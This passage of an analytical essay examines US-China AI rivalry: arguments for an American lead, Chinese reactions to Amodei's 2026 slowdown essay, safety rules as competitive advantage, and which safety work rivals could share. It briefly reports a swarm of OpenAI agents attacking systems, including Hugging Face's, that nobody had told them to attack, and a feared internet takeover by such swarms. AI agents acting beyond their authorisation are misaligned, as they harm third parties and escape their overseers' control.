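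His evidence varies in strength. He quotes an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping urged officials to "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". A government that was behind and merely frightened would probably say much the same. Suppose 95% of ambitious governments in China's position would give such a speech, and 80% of merely frightened ones. A listener who had thought ambition and fear equally likely would raise the chance of ambition only from 50% to 54%.

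Chhabra describes China's "dual circulation" policy as an attempt to make China independent of foreign supplies while making other countries depend on Chinese ones. Fear of an embargo explains the first aim better than the second, although a country that fears an embargo might also want a way to retaliate. Chhabra's own proposals include spreading American models, chips and data centres around the world while keeping them out of China's AI industry, so a Chinese official could describe American policy in nearly the same words.

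Chhabra also reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations in 2025, with the AI carrying out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attacks show that hackers working for the Chinese state will use frontier models offensively when they can get them. Their motive is still unclear, since states spy out of fear as well as ambition. Repression in Xinjiang is strong evidence of how the party treats people under its rule, but weaker evidence of what it wants from other countries.

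The combined evidence makes an aggressive China a serious possibility but does not rule out an insecure one. Glaser's suggestion that many states are both greedy and insecure fits the evidence at least as well. If he is right, a larger American lead would discourage some Chinese actions and provoke others.

### Spending the lead or keeping it

People who agree that the United States should lead disagree about what the lead is for. Some want to use part of it to develop AI more slowly. In his June essay, Amodei calls for compulsory outside testing of the most capable models and for government power to block their release, much as aviation authorities can ground unsafe aircraft. He says stricter rules may be needed if AI systems become more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes. In September 2026 he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to slow down. Elon Musk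 and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made similar appeals.

The Trump administration wants to keep the lead and rejects slowing down. Trump told the three executives that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Garekar (2026) found in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the president and his allies regarded the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving. The administration justified its refusal by pointing to the race with China, according to *Scoop*, an Axios article by Curi and Caputo (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

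Bessent shares the administration's view on this, though he has also led the talks on shared risks. In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). A week later he told Congress that AI companies could "stop any time they want to", as the Houston radio station KTRH reported in *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). The two remarks are hard to combine into a policy, because if losing to China would make everything else irrelevant, a government could hardly let its leading companies stop while Chinese ones carried on.

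A lead gives developers more time for safety work only if they use it that way. An administration that always moves at full speed can still claim other benefits from a lead, such as bargaining power and keeping the best systems out of Chinese hands, but not that it makes American developers more careful. Even Anthropic's paper leaves partly open whether the extra time would go to safety. It recommends closing gaps in export controls, stopping Chinese companies from copying American models and promoting American AI abroad, and none of these requires an American company to spend longer on testing.

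### How the rival reacts

A common objection is that China will react if the United States pulls ahead. The formula from the race model shows how much this could matter. If the leader's margin is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. Suppose it then doubles its margin to 0.4, but in a way that convinces the runner-up that losing would be twice as bad. Enmity rises to 0.8, and the leader can still maintain a safety level of only 0.5.

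If enmity was already at its maximum of 1, it cannot rise, and doubling the margin doubles the safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. The benefit of a larger lead depends a great deal on how hostile the rival already was, which is why the argument for keeping a lead relies so heavily on the claim about China's aims. The model also leaves out sabotage and the desperate gambles that Stafford and colleagues found a state might make after falling far behind.

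Anthropic's paper contains a small example of the reaction. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted in the paper wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic presents the remark as a sign of America's lead, but it also illustrates the security dilemma, because a model used to fix security bugs looked like a weapon to an analyst in a rival country.

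Anthropic has a reasonable reply on chips. China launched its main programmes for building a domestic chip industry years before the United States restricted sales, so they cannot have been a response to the restrictions. This shows that China wanted its own chips anyway, but the restrictions may still have affected its effort. Judging whether they did requires the wider evidence on export controls.

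Amodei also proposes a coalition of democracies that would be open to rivals. It would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Members would have to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, which the Chinese Communist Party could hardly do without changing how it governs. Amodei expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression". Anthropic stresses that its quarrel is with the party, not the Chinese people, but party officials decide how China responds.

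### How large a lead, and at what?

A "lead" can mean several things. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. Chhabra uses a similar division and warns that America could "sprint ahead" in building models and still lose its strategic advantage by adopting them too slowly. He also says China has a manufacturing and defence industrial base more than twice the size of America's and a commanding advantage in electricity supply.

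Only a lead in the models gives developers time to test a dangerous system before a rival has one. Trying to win a lead in adoption or exports could even make them hurry. Anthropic says that intelligence matters most, and its target of 12 to 24 months is more precise than anything Bessent or Chhabra offers. But it says "race" is a misleading word because the contest has no finish line. Without one, it is hard to say when the leader would be far enough ahead to relax. Chhabra's aim of keeping China behind "for as long as possible" has no stopping point either.

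A lead long enough for careful safety work may also look to China like one long enough to defeat it. Anthropic's upper target of two years is close to the three-year lead that Amodei compares to Marines facing swordsmen. If AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic expects, a two-year gap in 2028 could mean a greater difference in ability than a three-year gap today.

A small lead is less alarming, but it leaves little extra time for safety work. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, the top of Bessent's range, and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after a year, during which the United States makes six months' worth of progress and so gains six extra months for safety work. Stopping completely for six months would gain the same amount, because the extra time can't exceed the original lead unless the United States falls behind.

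The calculation is slightly too pessimistic if Chinese companies rely on copying. Anthropic maintains that they stay close partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. An American slowdown would give these companies less to learn from, so it would slow China somewhat as well.

Anthropic's answer to a small lead is to widen it first. Much depends on how the lead is widened. If the United States would reach some dangerous level of capability in 30 months and China in 36, the United States could wait up to six months without being overtaken, which would give researchers 36 months to prepare.

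| | United States could reach the level in | China reaches it in | American lead | Time for safety work before China gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 30 months | 36 months | 6 months | 36 months |
| **United States speeds up** | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| **United States delays China** | 30 months | 48 months | 18 months | 48 months |

Speeding up doubles the lead but adds nothing to the total time. It may still help a little by giving researchers longer to study the dangerous system itself, but it may hurt if Chinese companies copy the faster American models and arrive early. Delaying China adds a full year to the total time. On its own terms, the argument therefore supports measures that slow the rival, which Anthropic emphasises, much better than it supports building as fast as possible. Those measures are also the most likely to seem hostile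 to the rival.

### If China reasons the same way

A Chinese planner could make the same argument for China, saying that a lead would give Chinese developers time to be careful and Chinese diplomats more leverage. The planner could cite Amodei's own comparison with medieval swordsmen as evidence that an American lead would be dangerous, and the Senate testimony as proof that American aims are known. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who already believe that both sides of the American dispute over slowing down want to contain China. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper with its own reasons to promote this interpretation, but the Anthropic texts make the interpretation easy to defend.

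The two countries cannot both be ahead, so if both accept the argument, neither can feel safe. This problem most weakens the bargaining claim, because a government that believes it will get better terms once it is ahead has a reason to put off any binding agreement until it has caught up. Bessent's explanation of why the talks were possible could encourage China to delay for that reason.

Supporters of an American lead reply that the two cases differ because the United States has elections, independent courts and a free press, and China does not. These differences give most people a strong reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But they have little bearing on how China will behave, since Chinese officials don't share that preference and will act on their own fears.

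The reply also relies on democratic checks that Amodei considers inadequate. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop American agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of the most capable systems. A democracy's lead is safer than a dictatorship's only as long as the checks work, and he expects AI to strain them severely.

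### What would change a supporter's mind

If a lead buys time, as supporters claim, developers and governments should become more careful as the lead grows. The record so far is discouraging. ChinaTechNews reported that in September 2026, with the United States ahead, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Supporters can fairly answer that a lead of a few months was too small to test the idea. But Anthropic has named 12 months as a sufficient lead. If the gap grew beyond that and companies tested their models no longer than before, while the government still refused to regulate for fear of China, this part of the argument would have failed.

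The bargaining claim would be seriously weakened if China offered more as the gap narrowed and less as it widened. Continued talks are weak evidence either way, because both sides have reasons to talk whoever is ahead. If Chinese laboratories' models refused malicious requests about as often as their rivals' models, and the laboratories published equally thorough evaluations, most of the complaint about them would be resolved, but the worry about repression would remain.

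People who reject any pause assume that China would keep developing AI if America stopped. This would be refuted if China matched an American pause in a way outsiders could verify, and confirmed if China sped up during one. Neither has happened, so the assumption remains a guess, however confidently politicians state it.

China's aims are the hardest to test from outside. A country that is behind loses nothing by asking the leader to slow down, but it would give up a great deal by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres under limits that would stop it from catching up. A government bent on dominance would be unlikely to agree to such terms, so if China accepted them, supporters of the deterrence model would have good reason to reconsider. A refusal would reveal less, because a government that feared sabotage would also want to keep inspectors out.

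## The view that safety rules are a way to hold rivals back

Governments want to know who is proposing a limit on AI and what they stand to gain from it. Many Chinese officials and commentators, and quite a few Americans, suspect that safety rules mainly protect whoever is ahead. People who hold this view can still think AI is dangerous. They worry that even a rule that really would make AI safer could keep others from ever catching up.

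The clearest case so far of a rival treating a safety proposal as a hostile move came in September 2026. In an essay, Amodei called for a slowdown that would eventually need China's cooperation, but he also asked Washington to keep denying China advanced chips. Within two days, a Chinese state newspaper had called the essay a plan for a cold war, and the foreign ministry had also objected.

### One essay, two requests

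Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been speeding up AI development since about that summer, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He also thought that an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

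His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever other companies did.

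The third step depends on China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also urged the American government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and to stop smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. He expected these measures, if carried out well, to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, which he called the period when AI would matter most geopolitically.

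Amodei saw no contradiction. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical commentary, explains that in his view democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Chip controls protect that lead and so make a slowdown possible. Amodei also assured American readers that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may have needed to say this to win support in Washington, but to readers in Beijing, keeping that lead was bound to sound like the purpose of the plan.

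### Official replies and commentary

The foreign ministry responded officially on 14 September, two days after the essay appeared. Answering a question at a regular press conference, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that Guo also called on all parties to work together to promote open and inclusive AI development. Guo rebuked Amodei, but he did not deny the dangers Amodei had described or rule out every kind of slowdown.

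The commerce ministry had used harsher language the week before on a different subject, after three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. On 9 September, a ministry spokesperson called the accusation groundless and said that American companies also distilled Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson accused the United States of seeking technological hegemony and promised countermeasures if it used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese firms. The statement also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, on the basis of equality.

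Stan presents the ministry's remark about hegemony as an answer to Amodei. This is probably a mistake, since Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported nearly the same words three days before Amodei published his essay. Placing the remark next to the essay makes the Chinese government's complaint about trade and intellectual property look like an official rejection of a safety proposal.

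Most of the fierce language about the essay itself came from the *Global Times*, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. Its editorial of 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at curbing China's AI development and excluding China from global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial writers also used safety to argue for including China, saying that shutting it out would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

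People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) includes comments its reporters collected from Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a veteran observer of telecoms and technology policy, thought Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said the essay put safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interest into a single framework. In his view, a company that persuades people that AI will decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", with a higher valuation and more influence over policy. He added that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

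In Chen's article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai said more generally that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages. Two days later, in Qi's article, the trade researcher Li Yong called the slowdown proposal a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

These comments are a limited guide to Chinese opinion, because a state newspaper chose whom to quote. They are better evidence of which arguments the authorities are content to see in print. At least one of the experts had expressed similar concerns elsewhere. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, warned in April that raising barriers to entry in the name of national security could stifle AI development around the world. That article, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and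 openness*, appeared in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*.

A Chinese official who distrusted Anthropic's motives in September could also cite the company's own earlier recommendations. On 14 May, the day Trump met Xi in Beijing, Anthropic published a policy paper advising Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed".

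### Who gains when everyone slows down

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, made the main argument in the Chinese criticism, which is that a leader struggling to keep its advantage would like all its competitors to slow down. A leader that expects its rival to catch up can gain from a slowdown even if both countries obey the same limit.

In a hypothetical case, American models are six months ahead, but Chinese developers progress at 1.25 times the current American speed. Some dangerous capability is 24 months of American work away. Chip limits would reduce China's speed by a fifth, and a slowdown would halve the speed of whoever joins it. Under these assumptions, five policies lead to quite different results.

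| | American speed | Chinese speed | American lead disappears after | Someone first reaches the dangerous capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither country slows down** | 1 | 1.25 | 24 months | 24 months |
| **Only the United States slows down** | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 months | 24 months |
| **Only the United States slows down, with chip limits on China** | 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 30 months |
| **Both slow down** | 0.5 | 0.625 | 48 months | 48 months |
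| **Both slow down, with chip limits on China** | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | 48 months |

A joint slowdown doubles the time available for safety work from 24 months to 48. It also doubles how long the American lead lasts, which is Ma's point. A leader who cared only about safety could therefore make the same proposal as one who cared only about staying ahead, so the proposal gives a rival little evidence of which one it is dealing with.

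If China refuses to slow down, the chip limits add six months before anyone reaches the dangerous capability. If China agrees, the limits add no time in this example, and their only effect is to make the American lead permanent. Supporters can reply that China might cheat on an agreement, in which case the limits would still be useful. But the example shows why a Chinese negotiator would ask whether the limits would end once China had slowed down, and would doubt the offer if the answer was no.

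Ma's argument works only if China is catching up. If it were falling further behind, a joint slowdown would help it by making the gap grow more slowly. Qi's article supports Ma on this point by citing Stanford University's *2026 AI Index*, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The article also quotes analysts at the bank JPMorgan, who thought that Chinese models released that summer came close to the American frontier, though the United States still led. Real rules might not preserve a lead as neatly as the table suggests, since companies and countries can adapt to them.

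Some Westerners reached the opposite conclusion to the *Global Times* because of the one-sided slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that whoever wins with AI wins. If America slows down alone, its lead disappears in 8 months instead of 24, and the world gains no time. American hawks like Leavy were reacting to a slowdown that China may never join, while Chinese hawks like the *Global Times* were reacting to chip limits that China never accepted.

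The restrictions on China took effect before the limits Amodei wanted for American companies, which adds to the Chinese complaint. According to Asia Times (2026), the United States has barred exports of its best AI processors to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands' most advanced chipmaking machines have been off limits since 2019. These restrictions were already slowing China when Amodei wrote, while the limits he wanted still depended on agreement among competitors and on help from a government that opposed them. Some analysts therefore regard export controls as pacing that the United States imposes on China alone.

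In Amodei's defense, the three numbered steps start with his own company, then move to other companies in democracies, and reach China last. Letting in outside evaluators is also a burden for a company with secrets to protect, but it does not by itself slow anything down. Ma predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. Companies can prove him wrong by accepting delays that hurt them.

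### Safety rules as a business advantage

Chinese critics attribute the essay to commercial motives as well as geopolitical ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many Chinese developers release open models, which anyone can download and run, and charge little for access. Xiao Qian told the *Global Times* that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his company's advantage over them.

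Yao Xu and Guo Borui, two scholars at Fudan University, had already worked out this argument in more detail. Their paper *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), published in June, examines Amodei's earlier policy essay, which called for compulsory testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders. Yao and Guo point out that Anthropic already runs expensive tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. They argue that a law requiring everyone to test would cost Anthropic little extra but put a much heavier burden on start-ups, universities and developers of open models. Anthropic's past spending on safety would then become a market advantage.

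If a law required tests costing $50 million a year, a company already spending $45 million on them would have to spend another $5 million, while a competitor spending nothing would have to spend the full $50 million. If each had a development budget of $500 million, the law would take 1% of the first company's budget and 10% of the second's, which is the effect Yao and Guo describe.

But before the law, the careful company was spending $45 million a year more on testing than its competitor, and afterwards both spend $50 million. In this example the law removes a handicap the careful company had accepted but does not put it ahead. It gains an advantage only if testing costs it less than it costs others, perhaps because it has more experience, or if it can spread the cost over a much larger business. For a company with a $5 billion budget, $50 million is only 1%. The Fudan argument is therefore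 stronger for large companies than for careful ones.

Amodei proposed testing only for models that take more than a certain amount of computing power to train, so the law's effect on small developers also depends on where lawmakers set that threshold. Most universities and small start-ups would never reach a high threshold, but a low one, or one left unchanged as computing power became cheaper, would eventually cover the small developers that Yao and Guo have in mind.

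An American testing law would bind Chinese companies mainly when they sold their models in the United States or in countries with similar rules. Most of the Fudan argument about testing concerns competition between American companies. It connects to China through Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies, in which a safety standard could also determine who gets access to chips.

In the June essay, Amodei proposed banning fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, but only for domestic use. Yao and Guo ask why a policy meant to protect humanity should stop at the American border, and conclude that he shaped it to suit the Trump administration's priorities. An American could answer that Congress can ban the weapons at home by itself, whereas giving them up abroad while other countries kept them would be dangerous. That is reasonable, but it relies on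 the same fear of exploitation that drives a security dilemma. A Chinese reader will notice that the ban would protect Americans while still allowing the weapons to be used against China.

The day after Amodei published the June essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some of the company's own employees. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government was reportedly concerned about a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that other companies' models had the same capability.

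This episode partly supports the Fudan analysis. The company had just asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but when the government restricted the company's own models, it argued that the risk was being exaggerated. It may have been right about the risk, but its rivals could expect it to judge their models less generously. The episode also weakens the analysis, because a company that could shape regulation to suit itself would probably not have lost its two best models to an export order. Yao and Guo accept this last point, and warn that a company that ties itself to national strategy may suffer when the state extends its controls.

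Their analysis shows that Anthropic's proposals often match its interests, but not that the interests produced the proposals. The two scholars themselves write that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other. A company that sincerely believed in testing would start early and then ask for a law so that less careful competitors could not undercut it. The critics have interests too. Chinese developers would gain from weaker testing rules and better access to chips, and Chinese newspapers answer to a government that wants those developers to succeed. The arguments on both sides have to be judged separately from the motives of the people making them.

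### The same suspicion in America

Many of the accusations in the Chinese press would be familiar to an American reader. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks of AI worse, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that it was preparing to go public while telling investors its potential market was $30 trillion. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further and accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Although Palihapitiya was complaining about a company's power, the *Global Times* reporters quoted him to support their own case against a country.

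In the September essay, Amodei mentions that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, which means bending public rules to suit the businesses they are supposed to control. American critics with no stake in China's success also look at who benefits from a rule and wonder whether that was the intention. This suggests that Chinese distrust is not simply propaganda or a cultural misunderstanding.

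Some Americans apply the same reasoning to rules that China proposes. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a Chinese initiative for global AI governance in each year from 2023 to 2025. In May 2026, a Chinese vice minister promoted China's part in writing United Nations frameworks for AI. A week earlier, two Chinese AI experts had presented China's contributions to AI safety by video at a Capitol Hill discussion hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Wong and Fedasiuk see a campaign for influence, though a supporter of cooperation could find these efforts encouraging.

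Wong and Fedasiuk argue that a country that writes the technical standards can make them fit what its own companies already do, so those companies can export easily while foreign competitors have to adapt. They expect the spread of Chinese rules to raise costs for American AI companies. Three weeks later, Yao and Guo made a very similar argument about Anthropic. In their version, the advantage goes to a company that has already paid for compliance.

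Wong and Fedasiuk also object to what the Chinese government means by safety. A think tank under China's industry ministry produced a benchmark, a standard set of tests, with a "content safety" category that covers politically sensitive subjects such as territorial claims, historical questions and major national policies. A model could fail such a test by answering a question about Chinese history honestly. This example is a good reason to read a safety standard before adopting it. It is less relevant to rules against AI-assisted cyberattacks or systems that escape human control, because both governments have something to lose from these dangers.

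In practice, American export controls already limit what China can buy, while China's global initiatives are mostly proposals and general principles. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that Beijing's engagement may have been more for show than substance, but think Beijing would still gain diplomatically. They advise the United States to take part in international rule-making and make sure the results represent its interests, as a defence against Chinese influence. In July, Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, gave a hostile description of the same activity, saying that Washington was using talks on AI to push through global rules that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage.

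### China's own warnings and rules

Beijing seems to be preparing for AI risks, which it would have little reason to do if it thought they were an American invention. In September, China published the third edition of its framework for governing AI safety. The new edition covers autonomous agents, cybersecurity threats from frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). These are close to the dangers that led Amodei to call for a slowdown. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia University quoted in the article, thought that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume.

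ABC News reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. The ministry protects the state from foreign threats, so its interest is unlikely to be a concession to American opinion. But it may have different risks in mind than Amodei does, since "security" in Chinese policy includes political stability.

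China has been regulating AI in stages. Since 2022 it has kept a register of algorithms, and in 2026 regulators began to pay more attention to what AI systems do than to the content they produce, according to Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The government's control over infrastructure and companies may also make it less worried than American researchers are. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue system by shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. This confidence could be misplaced, because a shutdown in China would not stop a system that had spread abroad. Wang doubted that either the Chinese or the American government was ready for a real loss of control.

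Part of the dispute is over who writes the rules. Officials in Beijing can share many of Amodei's fears and still refuse a plan in which democracies set the standards first and then invite China to join. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, said China would certainly not accept a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". The commerce ministry's insistence on equality and Xin Qiang's warning about locked-in advantages fit this explanation.

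Writing safety rules jointly would not remove every objection, because some influential Chinese experts oppose a slowdown on its merits. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that regulation should aim to make systems trustworthy without holding back progress (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the *South China Morning Post*). China's latest five-year plan also makes the use of AI throughout the economy a main strategy for growth, and local governments offer money and cheaper rent to attract AI businesses. A government with those aims could welcome rules on testing and accident reporting while opposing limits on how fast its companies improve their models.

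China's access to chips remains a separate obstacle. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research centre, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power needed to build frontier models. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will never agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. On that view, giving Beijing a larger part in drafting the agreement would not be enough. The terms would also have to leave China some way of catching up, which is the hardest concession for supporters of an American lead to make.

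## The view that some safety work can be shared between rivals

A pacing deal would require the United States and China to settle whether China may catch up. Some researchers think the two countries can do useful safety work together without settling this question, if they choose the work carefully. Governments that would never build a model together could still agree on what counts as an AI accident, or jointly test a device that records how much computing power a data centre uses. On this view, the security dilemma is severe for some kinds of safety work but mild for others.

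*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that rivals can share some safety work. Its 22 authors, all at Western universities and research institutes, judged that rivals can share verification research and common protocols fairly easily, but that shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder. They include Robert Trager and Oscar Delaney, who have also written about how races and sabotage can go wrong.

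"Cooperation" here covers both joint projects and looser coordination, in which each party pursues the same goal separately. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed a common statement on AI in Seoul in 2024. The American and British safety institutes went further and tested a model together. Coordination gives a rival much less access to people, machines and secrets than a joint project does, so a government can refuse a joint project and still sign a common statement.

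American and Chinese academics have long worked together. By 2017 China had overtaken Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. Those figures end before 2023. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) describes a cooling relationship, including American investigations of Chinese researchers between 2018 and 2022. It also finds that Britain and Germany are closely tied to American AI research but not to Chinese AI research.

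### Four ways that sharing can go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether any proposed project would advance the global frontier (the most that any AI system can do), help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opening to do harm.

Speeding up AI development in both countries is a different risk from helping a rival catch up. Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones. A joint project that moves both countries forward by a month leaves the gap at six months, but everyone reaches any dangerous capability a month sooner. A project that moves only China forward, by two months, leaves the frontier where it was and cuts the gap to four months. An American official who mainly fears accidents will object to the first project, while one who mainly fears China will object to the second.

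Joint safety work can also expose sensitive information about things other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers have to know a lot about that infrastructure, and few governments would show it to a rival. A partner could also use the joint work to do harm, by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use or by running something else on computers meant for safety experiments.

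Governments already screen foreign research partners using sanctions lists, lists of controlled goods, and reviews of foreign investments. These checks mostly concern who the partner is and whether it has military links. Bucknall and colleagues wanted to add questions about the technology itself, since even a trustworthy partner can learn something dangerous from a project. Other projects, such as one about definitions, may offer an untrustworthy partner nothing to gain.

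### How the four fields compare

Bucknall and colleagues rated each field on each risk.

| | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
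| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research is about checking claims that someone has already made. A developer might declare how much computing power it used to train a model, and a device in the data centre could confirm the figure. Knowing how to build that device does not help anyone build a better model. The parties can also decide beforehand what the check will reveal. An inspector with a model and a dataset could confirm that the developer trained the model on that dataset, which is a much narrower task than finding out what the developer trained it on.

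Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which would let each country run its own reporting system and still compare results. Its drafters would mostly write down what both sides already know, and they could leave out anything that touches on national security.

Infrastructure means the machines and software that safety researchers use. A computing cluster shared by several countries would allow expensive experiments on large models, but the same chips could be used to train a harmful one, and a partner could tamper with the system. Despite these risks, Bucknall and colleagues think partners using the same machines have a better chance of noticing what the others are doing. They worry less about general testing software such as Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot*, which an international network of safety institutes used in a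 trial of joint testing.

Evaluations are harder to share because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Sharing a technique like that with a rival helps it improve its models. A test of hacking ability also gives the rival a score to aim for, and a test involving biological or nuclear weapons may require knowledge that governments keep secret. Sharing tests for false or biased answers is much less risky, and foreign partners are especially useful for testing models in many languages.

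The fields differ less than a division into easy and hard suggests. No rating is higher than moderate. Evaluations do no worse than verification on openings for harm, and only half a step worse on each of the other risks. The ratings are the authors' judgements, based on reasoning about each field rather than on the outcomes of past projects. Projects within a field can also differ more than the fields themselves do. A joint test for biased answers is probably safer than a joint design for tamper-proof chips, although it belongs to the harder field. A government would do better to ask the four questions about each project than to approve or reject a whole field.

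### What earlier rivals shared

Supporters of sharing often cite permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for these locks in the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who rely on a history by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The United States benefited from Soviet locks because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans.

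The United States shared less about its nuclear weapon locks than people sometimes imply. The early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without giving away anything sensitive about their weapons. They were describing an existing device to a rival that could build its own, which is quite different from doing research together. A method for controlling an AI system may be much harder to describe without also describing the system.

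American policymakers decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan, however, according to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND. They feared that Pakistan, with better control over its weapons, would keep them at a higher state of readiness, raising the total risk. This is the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues modelled, and it worried officials even though the locks had no use beyond securing weapons. RAND adds that the Americans and Soviets had a record of earlier contact, and that the lack of such a record made cooperation with China and Pakistan harder.

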